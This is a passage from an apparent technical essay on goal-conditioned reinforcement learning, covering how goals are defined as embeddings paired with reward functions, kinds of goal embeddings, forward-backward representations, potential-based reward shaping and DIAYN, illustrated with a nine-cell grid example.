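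Colas and colleagues interpret the mixing parameter as a goal embedding, though the *Agent57* paper doesn't describe it as a goal. If the selection algorithm counts as part of the agent, Agent57 even chooses its own goals. Each code selects a reward function, which fits the definition of a goal as an embedding paired with a reward function, but the discount factor fits less well. Two codes with the same $\beta$ but different discount factors would share a reward function and differ only in how far ahead the agent looks, which is not obviously a difference in what it is trying to achieve.

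The match with psychology is weaker still, because "the game score plus 0.3 times novelty" doesn't describe a future object in any ordinary sense. And since *Agent57* selects its codes by the game score they bring, a code works more like a strategy for a fixed goal. It could still be a goal, since people adopt some goals as means to others, as when someone throws a party to become popular. But a party is something to bring about, while $\beta$ only sets the weight of novelty in the reward.

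A language model given an instruction can fit the definition fully or only in part. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to act in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The model's prompt contained a description of the current state and an instruction, and a separate function returned 1 if a state satisfied the instruction and 0 if not. This fits the definition fully because the instruction is paired with a reward function. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a similar set-up for language-model agents, but its function scores the whole run instead of a single state.

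In ordinary use, a chatbot typically gets only the instruction, and nothing scores its answer. The robot arm's policy doesn't use its reward function after training either. If an agent had to be able to assess its own progress to have a goal, as Colas and colleagues' rationale suggests, many standard goal-conditioned agents would have no goals.

There is some evidence that a language model can represent a destination internally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained separate decoders on the internal activity of a language-model agent navigating a grid. The decoders recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This supports the "representation" part of Elliot and Fryer's definition, at least for goals that are places.

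*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) denies that a language model without memory is an agent, partly because such a model doesn't pursue goals across interactions. Colas and colleagues' definition doesn't require a goal to last that long, so an agent can have the goal of reaching (1,2) for just five moves.

### Too liberal or too strict?

Lintunen and colleagues accept that the definition is broad. They write that any behaviour definable as an attempt to maximise some reward function counts as a goal and a skill, and that the code only has to indicate which reward function applies.

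In one of their experiments, the goals are 20 arbitrary numbers given to a simulated running robot. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the robot's state and estimates the probability $q(g \mid s)$ that the robot is following number $g$. The reward is

$$R_g = \log q(g \mid s) - \log p(g)$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of drawing that number. If all 20 are equally likely, the robot earns nothing when the discriminator is guessing at random and $\log 20 \approx 3$ when it is certain of the right answer. At the start of training, the number 7 stands for no behaviour in particular. It acquires a content only as the robot and the discriminator settle on a recognisable way of moving. It is hard to see what future object the robot represents on its first attempt at "7".

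Not every input that affects behaviour is a goal, because a goal embedding has to select the reward function. Suppose the grid agent also receives a map of the walls. A new map may change its route, but the rewards stay the same, so the map is information and not a goal. Similarly, telling a chatbot that it is raining may change the best answer to a question about what to wear, while the instruction "answer in French" changes the standard for a good answer. Without this condition, any input that affects behaviour would count as a goal. The definition is still broad enough to include goals such as walking fast, which a definition limited to target states would leave out.

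The definition allows a single-purpose agent to have a goal, provided the agent represents that goal separately. If the definition required many goals, it would be open to the objection that a person who has wanted only one thing all her life still wants it, even if she could not have wanted anything else. A planner with a map of the grid and a destination entry that has always been (1,2) has one goal, and if somebody overwrites the entry, it will plan a new route. The Q-learner has no such entry. The definition distinguishes the two agents, even though they may behave identically for years until the destination changes.

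However, a Q-learner could satisfy this definition if it were given a constant extra input, $z_g$, which would complete the pair without changing anything else. The definition therefore also needs to require that the embedding influence behaviour, so that a different embedding would lead the agent to act differently. Colas and colleagues mention this condition in their discussion of commitment but leave it out of the formula. With it, the definition excludes the Q-learner and includes the planner. It also includes the thermostat, so having a goal in the formal sense is not evidence of foresight.

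### Later use of the definition

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil et al., 2022) adopts this pair, writing it as $(z^g, R^g)$. The paper studies agents that choose their own goals and sometimes need each other's help to achieve them. Each agent has its own internal reward function, so two agents may score the same event differently.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer co-wrote the survey and two later papers that don't define a goal as an embedding paired with a reward function. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre et al., 2023) defines a goal as any element of a goal space. The reward function is a separate part of the problem, and it takes both the goal and the whole history as input. In *MAGELLAN*, a goal consists of an instruction and a starting state, which in the survey's terms belongs to the task.

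Recent work on language models uses the survey's vocabulary more than its formula. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) uses "autotelic" for agents that write their own goals in plain language, within limits set by their instructions. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) cites the survey for methods that let agents generate, select and practise goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also cites it, and compares the goals language models choose with those people choose. A goal sentence that a model writes for itself supplies only the embedding, so something else must determine whether the model has succeeded.

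Other researchers omit the reward function or replace both it and the embedding. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also studies policies that take a goal as input, but judges them by their probability of achieving it, with no reward function in the definition. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) restate the definition as an embedding and an achievement function, then propose a single construct to replace both. They define a goal as a ranking of possible courses of experience, or more exactly of probability distributions over them. Those that the goal ranks as equally good form one "telic state". If you only want to get to the park, all six routes in their example belong together, but if you also want coffee on the way, they split into those that pass the café and those that don't.

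Amir and colleagues object that pairing a goal embedding with a reward function presupposes a way of describing states. The embedding (1,2) makes sense only after somebody has divided the world into cells, and they think an agent's goals should help determine how it divides the world.

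## Goal embeddings

Colas and colleagues describe several kinds of goal embedding, some of which designers write by hand and some of which agents learn.

### The main kinds

The simplest code is a position in a list. If an agent has $N$ possible goals, the *one-hot* embedding of goal $i$ is a vector of $N$ numbers, with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else:

$$z_i = (0, \dots, 0, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$$

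This code identifies a goal without describing it, so each position in the list needs its own reward function. In one example, one code stands for reaching guitars and another for reaching keys.

Other codes describe the situation the agent should bring about. A function $\varphi$ turns each state into a short list of features, and the embedding is a target value for those features:

$$z_g = \varphi(s_g)$$

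Here $s_g$ is a state in which the agent has achieved the goal. In the grid, $\varphi(s)$ is the pair $(x, y)$, and for the robot arm it is the object's position. One reward function can work for every goal because it only compares $\varphi(s)$ with $z_g$.

If the state is a camera image, $\varphi$ is hard to write by hand. An 84 by 84 greyscale image has 7,056 pixel values, and comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor way to check whether a block is in the right place. Researchers therefore train a neural network, the encoder $e$, to compress each image into a shorter *latent code*. The embedding of a goal image $x_g$ is $z_g = e(x_g)$.

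Some goals leave most of the state open. Many different states satisfy "grow any blue object", so no single target point captures it. One option is to pass the sentence through a language encoder $f$, which gives $z_g = f(\text{sentence})$. Another is to use a set of *atoms*, elementary statements that are true or false of a state. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, describe both states and goals this way. The goal of stacking block $a$ on $b$ and $b$ on $c$ is

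$$z_g = \{\text{ON}(a,b),\ \text{ON}(b,c)\}$$

and the agent has achieved it when every atom in $z_g$ is true of the current state. The other blocks can be anywhere.

An embedding can also be a vector of weights over several objectives:

$$z_g = (\beta_1, \dots, \beta_N), \qquad R_g(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s)$$

The mixing parameter in *Never Give Up* is a code of this kind. If one objective has all the weight, the vector is one-hot.

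### Two codes for nine cells

Suppose the grid agent trains with eight of the nine cells as goals, and someone then asks it to go to the ninth, (2,3). Whether it has any basis for doing so depends on how the goals are encoded.

A neural network typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, $W$. For a one-hot code, this just selects one column of the matrix. For coordinates, it mixes two columns:

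$$W z_i = w_i \qquad\qquad W \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = x\, w_x + y\, w_y$$

With the one-hot code, training changes column $w_i$ only when the goal is cell $i$. The column for (2,3) therefore keeps its initial random values, and the agent behaves arbitrarily when given this goal. With coordinates, every training goal helps set $w_x$ and $w_y$, and the network uses the same two columns for (2,3).

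The distances between codes show the same difference. Any two one-hot codes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the code for (2,3) is no closer to its neighbour (3,3) than to (1,1) at the opposite end of the grid. In coordinates, (2,3) lies halfway between (1,3) and (3,3), which are six and four moves from (1,1), respectively. A learner that interpolates linearly between those two distances will correctly estimate that (2,3) is five moves away.

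However, a guess based on coordinates can be wrong. If the missing goal is (1,2) instead, it lies between (1,1), which takes one move (staying put), and (1,3), which takes six. Averaging these gives 3.5, but (1,2) actually takes five moves. The guess is too low because the coordinates don't show the wall. A code that reflected how the agent can move would place (1,1) and (1,2) far apart.

### Codes learned from observed states

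Embeddings of language goals usually come from an encoder trained together with the policy or the reward function. For image goals, a common method is to train a generative model, which learns to produce new images like those in its training data.

RIG, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each image the robot has seen into a short code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a simple, known distribution, so that a code drawn at random from it usually decodes to a plausible image. RIG draws such a code as a goal and rewards the robot for getting close to it:

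$$R_g(s) = -\lVert e(s) - z_g \rVert$$

The robot can therefore practise without anyone choosing its goals or scoring its attempts. But the encoder is trained to rebuild images, which may require different information from the goal. A small object covers few pixels, so an encoder can leave it out and still rebuild the image quite well. Two positions on either side of a thin wall may also look nearly the same, which is the problem that coordinates have in the grid.

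The goals also depend on what the robot has already seen. If its arm is in one corner in 90% of the images, most of the goals it draws will be there too. Skew-Fit (Pong et al., 2020) gives rare images more weight when it trains the generative model. If the weights were inversely proportional to frequency, the common 90% and the rare 10% would count equally, because 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 0.1 × 1/0.1. Colas and colleagues point out that methods like these still draw goals only from the region spanned by past experience, while an agent that uses language can recombine words into goals it has never encountered.

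### Codes computed from a reward function

Instead of starting with a target, one can start with a reward function and calculate a code from it. *Successor features* do this for rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen by the designer:

$$r(s) = \varphi(s)^\top w$$

For a given policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature, $\psi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\right]$. The value of the state is then $\psi(s)^\top w$, which is computed by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose a policy is expected to collect a discounted total of 1.7 pieces of wood and 0.8 pieces of stone. If each piece of wood gives a reward of 1 and each piece of stone gives 3, the value is 1.7 + 2.4 = 4.1. If these rewards change, only $w$ changes, so $w$ can serve as the goal embedding.

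This approach works only if the designer chooses the right features. If the features of the grid are just $x$ and $y$, the reward is $w_1 x + w_2 y$. This is always highest in a corner, so no choice of weights expresses the goal of reaching the centre cell, (2,2). Nine features, one for each cell, would solve the problem, but then the weights for reaching a single cell are a one-hot code again. Touati and Ollivier (2021) note in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that a continuous space would need infinitely many such features.

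Their alternative, the *forward-backward representation*, learns the features as well. The agent first explores without any rewards. It learns a function $B(s')$, which describes how to get to a state, and a function $F(s,a,z)$, which describes where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if it follows the policy with code $z$. Both functions output $d$ numbers. If the rewards depend only on the state, training aims at

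$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s') \approx M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$$

where $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$ is the expected discounted time that the agent will spend in $s'$, and $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in the training data. The policy chooses the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

When somebody supplies a reward function $r$, the agent calculates its code as an average over states from the training data, weighted by reward:

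$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

To see why this works, note that the expected return of an action is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there. Substituting the formula for $M$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a,s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z_r)^\top \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

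So the score the policy maximises is its own expected return. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action satisfies the Bellman equation and is therefore optimal.

If the reward is 1 in cell (1,2) and 0 elsewhere, only one term of the average is nonzero, so $z_r$ is a multiple of $B(1,2)$. Scaling $z_r$ doesn't change the best action, just as changing the reward from 1 to 7 doesn't, so the agent can use $B(1,2)$ itself as the code. The formula has no rule for stopping once the agent reaches the cell, so the goal is to reach the cell and stay there.

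### Zero-shot pursuit of a new reward

Researchers call this *zero-shot* because the agent can pursue a reward it has never seen without further training or planning. It only calculates $z_r$ and runs the policy it already has. But if nobody can write down the reward function, the agent has to visit states and observe their rewards before it can take the average.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game *Ms. Pacman*. With enough dimensions, it reached single target states about as reliably as agents trained specifically for that. It also handled tasks that those agents could not take on after training. For example, to reach $s_0$ while avoiding $s_1$, it used the code $B(s_0) - \lambda B(s_1)$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for visiting $s_1$.

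Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, applied the method to a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. Forward-backward training alone tends to collapse to a few policies that are not much use, so they added a term that rewards the agent for moving like the people in a large collection of motion recordings. A user can specify what the resulting model, Meta Motivo, should do in three ways:

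| What the user supplies | Code |
|---|---|
| States with their rewards | The average of $r(s_i)B(s_i)$ |
| A target pose $s$ | $B(s)$ |
| A recorded movement $s_1, \dots, s_n$ | The average of $B(s_i)$ |

Tirinzoni and colleagues found that Meta Motivo was competitive with methods trained separately for each task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on Meta Motivo's algorithm and describes its space of codes as smooth and semantic.

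Zero-shot policies aren't necessarily optimal, though. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is 45 for the grid. With fewer dimensions, the predicted returns for some reward functions will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. In continuous spaces the required number is infinite, so every practical system is an approximation.

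These errors can be mild in practice. In one of Touati and Ollivier's mazes, an agent with a 25-dimensional embedding often stopped next to its goal because the embedding didn't clearly distinguish nearby cells. Touati and Ollivier also argue that an agent needs only $2n$ embedding dimensions to navigate an $n$-dimensional grid. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' result, because rewards for reaching places are a small part of all possible rewards.

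Zheng and colleagues identify another difficulty. Because $F$ and the policy depend on each other, it is unclear whether training converges. Their simpler version learns the representation for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once. It performed 24% better on average across ten simulated control domains.

These codes are computed from the reward function, whereas in the pair $(z_g, R_g)$ the embedding determines the reward function, so they don't fit neatly into that pair. The computation also loses information. Two reward functions with the same average $z_r$ produce the same behaviour, so the code represents a class of reward functions. Pairing it with one member of the class attributes a more specific goal to the agent than its behaviour supports.

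### What makes a vector represent a goal

A designer could swap the codes of (1,2) and (3,3), so that an agent given the input (3,3) goes to (1,2) and earns its reward there. An agent meant to reach (1,2) still does so, as long as the policy and the reward function both use the new codes.

This works for any such change. Let $h$ be a one-to-one map that gives every embedding a new code, $z' = h(z)$. Now let the reward function and the policy undo the map before they use the code:

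$$R'(\cdot \mid z') = R_\mathcal{G}\big(\cdot \mid h^{-1}(z')\big), \qquad \pi'(a \mid s, z') = \pi\big(a \mid s, h^{-1}(z')\big)$$

For every goal, the new agent has the same action probabilities and receives the same rewards as the old one, although all its codes are different. Which goal a vector represents therefore depends on how the reward function and the policy use it, not on the numbers themselves.

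Forward-backward representations have this freedom because, as Touati and Ollivier note, training doesn't determine $F$ and $B$ uniquely. Multiplying $B$ by an invertible matrix $C$ also multiplies every code $z$ by $C$. If we then replace $F^\top$ with $F^\top C^{-1}$, every action keeps its score, since $F^\top C^{-1} C z = F^\top z$.

Colas and colleagues compare the embedding to a map that the agent follows. The reward function and the policy are then the legend needed to read the map, and the relabelling argument shows that a designer can move content between the map and the legend. One rule explains all nine codes if they are coordinates, but if they are arbitrary numbers from 1 to 9, the legend has to list what each number stands for. The number 7 looks more compact than a pair of coordinates only because the reward function and the policy store the rest of the information.

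This fits Gallistel's two conditions for a representation, that its structure matches what it represents and that it is used in decisions. Scrambled coordinates still match the layout of the grid, but only for a system that can unscramble them. A vector copied out of the agent onto paper doesn't represent any particular cell.

### What the choice of code still affects

The relabelling argument applies to a finished agent, whose designer can build $h^{-1}$ into the policy. An agent that is still learning has to learn the code too, and some codes are much easier to learn than others.

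Suppose someone swaps the coordinate codes of (2,3) and (2,1) before training, and (2,3) is again the goal that the agent never practises. Its code now lies halfway between the codes of (1,1) and (3,1), which are one and two moves away. The learner correctly estimated five moves without the swap, but now estimates 1.5. The swap would not affect an agent that had learned all nine goals, because that agent would not have to generalise.

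Ståhlberg and Geffner's experiments show that the form of the goals an agent practises can matter a lot. They used hindsight relabelling, in which the agent learns from a failed attempt by treating something it did achieve as the goal. The new goal was the entire final state in one version, and the largest part of the original goal that the agent had achieved in another. For example, if the goal was a tower of four blocks and the agent stacked three of them, the second version treated the attempt as a success at stacking three.

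The agents were tested on 1,500 planning problems, most of them larger than those in training. In one domain, they trained with at most 14 blocks and were tested with between 20 and 50. Agents that had practised parts of the original goal solved 82.4% of the problems, compared with 51.0% for those that had practised reaching entire states. Because the two groups also practised different goals, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coding. But the code made it possible to break a goal into parts, since removing an atom from a set can still leave a meaningful goal.

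A goal with only one atom can't be divided like this. In a maze where the goal was a single location, the agents that practised parts of the goal never succeeded in 120 hours of training. Ståhlberg and Geffner's third version replaces the specific objects in a goal with variables, so that "be at this location" becomes "be at some location". The agent can then learn from wherever it ends up. This version consistently solved the maze and solved 78.6% of the 1,500 problems.

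The code also affects the result of combining goals. The average of the coordinate codes for (1,2) and (3,2) is (2,2), which is the code for a third cell. Adding two forward-backward codes is the same as adding their reward functions, because $z_r$ is a sum over rewards. Touati and Ollivier used $B(g_0) + B(g_1)$ to send an agent to whichever of two targets was closer, although the agent had never trained on that request.

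### Goals that change which states there are

All these embeddings take the agent's description of the world as given, but in people the goal seems to affect that description. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) gives the example of two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing through slalom gates. Different features of the scene are relevant to each skier.

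Molinaro and Collins review several experiments that support this. In one, monkeys judged either the colour or the direction of moving dots, depending on a cue. The same dots produced different activity in the prefrontal cortex depending on which feature the monkeys had to judge. In another, people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several areas of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current goal, not just which object it was.

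These findings are less of a problem for the formal definition than they may seem. A goal-conditioned policy receives both the state and the embedding, so its internal activity can also differ when the state is the same and the goal is different. Some networks are even built for this. In a method called gated attention, the network multiplies each state feature by a number that it calculates from the goal:

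$$\text{input} = s \odot \varphi(z_g)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If the number for colour is zero, the rest of the policy can't distinguish a red block from a blue one while it pursues that goal.

Molinaro and Collins describe another experiment, in which participants saw a face and a scene blended into one image and had to say which was stronger. They earned money for accuracy, plus a bonus whenever the correct answer was a particular category, such as "face", regardless of what they answered. They had nothing to gain from misreporting, but their answers and brain activity still shifted towards the category that paid the bonus. This result is harder to accommodate in the formal set-up, where a goal changes how the agent scores and responds to a state, but not which state the agent takes itself to be in.

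According to Molinaro and Collins, goal-dependent representations make it easier to choose an action, but reconfiguring them takes effort, which may be one reason people resist switching goals. An agent that receives a new vector $z_g$ can switch goals without this effort.

Amir and colleagues go further and derive the states from the goal. In symbols, the telic states of a goal $g$ are

$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g$$

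Here $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of all probability distributions over experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. The rest of the formula divides this set into groups of distributions that rank equally under the goal. The colour of the pedestrian signal separates good prospects from bad ones for a person who wants to cross a busy road, but it may make no difference to a person trying to hail a taxi, for whom it matters whether an approaching car is a free taxi.

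*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) describes an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line. Its goal is to end up near +2 and not near −2. The agent can't detect differences in probability smaller than 0.1, so its policies fall into three groups, which serve as its states: those that clearly favour the region near +2, those that clearly favour the region near −2, and the rest. When the goal region moves from +2 to +2.5, the first group becomes too different from the agent's usual policy to reach in one change of the permitted size. The algorithm then changes the agent's states to suit the new goal by adding an intermediate group that the agent can reach first.

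In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) analysed real rats that used smells to choose between two wells, which differed in how much sugar water they gave and how quickly. They scored each rat's history by a weighted sum of large versus small amounts, short versus long delays, and right versus left choices, and looked for the weights that gave the rat's behaviour the highest score. The rats' weights for large amounts and short delays were higher than those of simulated animals that chose at random. This shows that the rats preferred to get more sugar water and to get it sooner, which an ordinary reward-based model would also predict. The three weights and the formula that scores a history look very much like a goal embedding paired with a goal-achievement function.

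Telic states also depend on a given set of observations and actions. They group sequences of these, so they can't separate two experiences that look the same to the agent from beginning to end. They improve on a fixed set of states by taking history into account, so they can separate the walks that end in the same park by whether they passed the café.

Learned feature spaces resolve part of the objection. In RIG and in forward-backward representations, training rather than the designer determines which differences between states the codes preserve. In Touati and Ollivier's continuous maze, the learned codes placed points on opposite sides of a wall far apart, which hand-written coordinates fail to do. But the encoder uses the same learned distinctions for every goal. Gated attention can remove some of these distinctions based on the current goal, but it can't restore any that the encoder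 has dropped. For instance, if an image encoder has learned to ignore a small key on the floor, no goal embedding in its code space can represent picking up the key.

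## Goal-achievement reward functions

The goal-achievement function $R_g$ specifies two things that the goal embedding doesn't: how close the agent must get to the goal to succeed, and whether it earns any reward for getting closer before then.

Colas and colleagues describe four main forms. In the table, $D$ measures distance, $\varphi$ turns a state into features, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance and $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

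| Form | Reward in state $s$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if $D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \varepsilon$, otherwise 0 | Get the block within 5 cm of a point |
| Negative distance | $-\alpha\, D(\varphi(s), z_g)$ | Bring the camera image closer to a goal image |
| Binary classifier | 1 if $s$ satisfies the condition $z_g$, otherwise 0 | "Grow any blue object" |
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i \beta_i R_i(s)$ | Game score plus 0.3 times novelty |

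The arrival reward in the grid is a threshold reward with a small tolerance, such as 0.5. The tolerance is part of the goal. If it were 1.2, an agent with the goal (1,2) would succeed without leaving (1,1), because the straight-line distance between the two cells is 1 and the formula ignores the wall.

A threshold reward gives an untrained agent very little to learn from, because every reward is 0 until it happens to reach the goal. A reward equal to the negative distance to the goal changes with almost every step, so the agent gets feedback from the start.

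The reward function for a goal expressed in language doesn't have to use a classifier. Colas and colleagues also mention training a generator to turn the sentence into specific target features, then scoring the distance to those features. When the reward is a weighted sum, no state counts as success, so "goal-achievement function" is a loose name for it.

### Scoring one walk for every goal

Because the goal embedding is an input to the shared reward function $R_\mathcal{G}$, the agent can store transitions without rewards. In Colas and colleagues' general algorithm for agents that set their own goals, the memory holds only $(s, a, s')$. During training, the agent samples old transitions, pairs them with goals that may differ from the ones it was pursuing at the time, and only then computes the rewards, as hindsight relabelling requires.

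The five-move walk from (1,1) to (1,2) gives five training examples when scored only for the original goal, and one of them has a reward of 1. Scoring the same walk for all nine goals gives 45 examples, five of which have a reward of 1, one for each cell the agent entered.

Nine separate functions would allow the same rescoring, but a shared function also covers goals nobody listed. If the grid had a fourth column, the rule "1 if $s'$ equals $z_g$" would already score the new cells. But a mistake in the shared function can affect every goal.

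### Two natural rewards that disagree

Suppose a designer replaces the arrival reward for (1,2) with the negative straight-line distance from the cell the agent enters:

$$R_g(s,a,s') = -\lVert s' - (1,2) \rVert$$

Both rewards look like reasonable ways to express the goal of reaching (1,2). An agent that stays at (1,1) is always at distance 1, so it gets −1 at every step. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The five-move route passes through cells at distances of 1.41, 2.24, 2, 1 and 0, so its return is

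$$-1.41 - 0.9 \times 2.24 - 0.81 \times 2 - 0.729 \times 1 - 0 = -5.8$$

and the agent should go. At a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth −2 and the route is worth

$$-1.41 - 0.5 \times 2.24 - 0.25 \times 2 - 0.125 \times 1 - 0 = -3.2$$

so the best policy never reaches the goal. The switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.8.

The wall causes the disagreement. The negative distance rewards being near (1,2), and (1,1) is already near it. The route first takes the agent further from (1,2), and at a low discount factor this early loss outweighs the later gain. Under the arrival reward, the route is better than staying at any discount factor above zero, because only arriving earns anything. Abel and Ho take a reward function's meaning to be its ranking of policies, so by their standard the two functions express different goals when the discount factor is 0.5.

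### Potential-based shaping

Keeping the arrival reward and adding a bonus equal to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, makes things worse. From (2,2), an agent can finish the episode and collect 1 for progress and 1 for arriving, for a total of 2. It can also step back to (3,2) for no reward, step forward again for a reward of 1, and repeat. At a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this forever gives a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so an agent that maximises its return never arrives.

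Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it earned a reward for progress (quoted in Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016). Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and sets herself the intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless she also minds getting slower, her best plan is to alternate forever between getting faster and getting slower.

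Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds this term to the reward for each transition:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving back then costs what moving forward earned, after discounting. Over a whole walk the terms cancel in pairs, because each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added:

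$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the agent reaches the goal, $\Phi(s_T)$ is 0. If it never does, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards 0 as the walk goes on. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. For a start at (1,1), this term is 1, so every return from there rises by 1.

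| Reward | Stay, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Route, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Stay, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Route, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Negative distance | −10 | −5.8 | −2 | −3.2 |
| Arrival plus shaping | 1 | 1.656 | 1 | 1.063 |

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single transitions in a loop can still earn a positive bonus under shaping. For example, staying at (1,1) earns 0.1 per step at a discount factor of 0.9. But the discounted bonuses add up to 1, which the agent would have received anyway.

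*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives the result for any transition function, so the designer needn't know where the walls are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if the starting state is random, shaping shifts every policy's value by the same expected starting potential, which preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one. Abel and Ho use shaping as their example of changing a goal's form without changing its meaning. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term, unless it only rescales the reward, can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses such a term therefore has to know more about the environment.

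The one condition on the potential, stated in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that it must be zero in every state that ends the episode. If the goal cell had a potential of −2, arriving on the fifth move would add $0.9^5 \times (-2) = -1.18$ to the return. This loss is larger than the 0.656 that arriving is worth, so the agent would get a higher return by avoiding the goal.

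The guarantee also covers only which behavior is optimal, not how quickly the agent learns it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first move of the detour earns a shaping reward of −0.27, while staying put earns 0.1, so shaping based on straight-line distance initially steers the learner away from the correct route.

Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora that explains why such a bad hint does no lasting harm. A Q-learner that starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards makes the same choices as one that starts with $\Phi(s)$ in its table and receives no shaping, if only the differences between action values affect its choices. The potential works like an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience can correct. This suggests treating the potential as part of the agent's beliefs rather than its goal.

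### Learning the function

A formula that recognises a blue object in a camera image is hard to write, so researchers sometimes train the reward function instead. For goals expressed in language, the reward function is a classifier that estimates whether a state fits a sentence. Colas and colleagues mention one such system that learned from a dataset of expert examples and another, IMAGINE, that learned from descriptions of what the agent had done while exploring.

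For goals given as images, several groups learn the distance from data. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues, and Hartikainen and colleagues, trained networks to estimate the square root of the number of steps between two states. In the grid, this would put (1,1) at a distance of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ from (1,2) instead of 1. An agent that stayed put would receive a reward of −2.24 at every step, while one following the route would receive −2, −1.73, −1.41, −1 and then 0. The route gives a higher reward at each step, so it has the higher return at every discount factor, and the negative distance works as a reward without correction. However, the network learns distances from walks the agent has taken, so it has no data showing that (1,2) is five moves away until the agent has found its way round the wall.

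### DIAYN and the missing object

A learned function can also create a goal that no person had in mind. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the method used to train the running robot with 20 numbered goals. The policy receives a number $z$ for each episode, and its reward is highest in states from which the learned function, called the discriminator, can identify $z$.

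This reward is part of a larger objective, which the agent and the discriminator maximise together:

$$\mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z \mid S] + \mathcal{H}[A \mid S, Z]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is highest when all numbers are equally likely, which Eysenbach and colleagues ensure by fixing the distribution. An earlier method learned the distribution instead. It sampled the more distinctive behaviours more often, so only these got enough practice to improve, and the method soon used just a handful of numbers. The second term rewards states that make the number easy to infer. The third rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while following a given number. Without it, two behaviours could differ only slightly and still be perfectly distinguishable. When the agent acts randomly, its behaviours must be farther apart, because it would otherwise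 stray into states that suggest a different number.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that in a gridworld the best solution divides the states evenly among the behaviours, and that each behaviour spends equal time in every state of its share. With three numbers, the nine-cell grid might split into its three rows. Number 1 would then mean wandering in the bottom row. Simulated bodies trained with the method learned to run forwards and backwards, hop and do flips. Some of these behaviours solved standard benchmark tasks, although the agent never received the reward for those tasks.

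After training, one can describe being in the bottom row as number 1's "future object" in Elliot and Fryer's sense. An agent can also learn to give up reward at first to reach states that earn more later, as the grid agent does when it takes the detour. In one experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway, where all behaviours looked alike, and learned to walk through it to a large room where they could separate.

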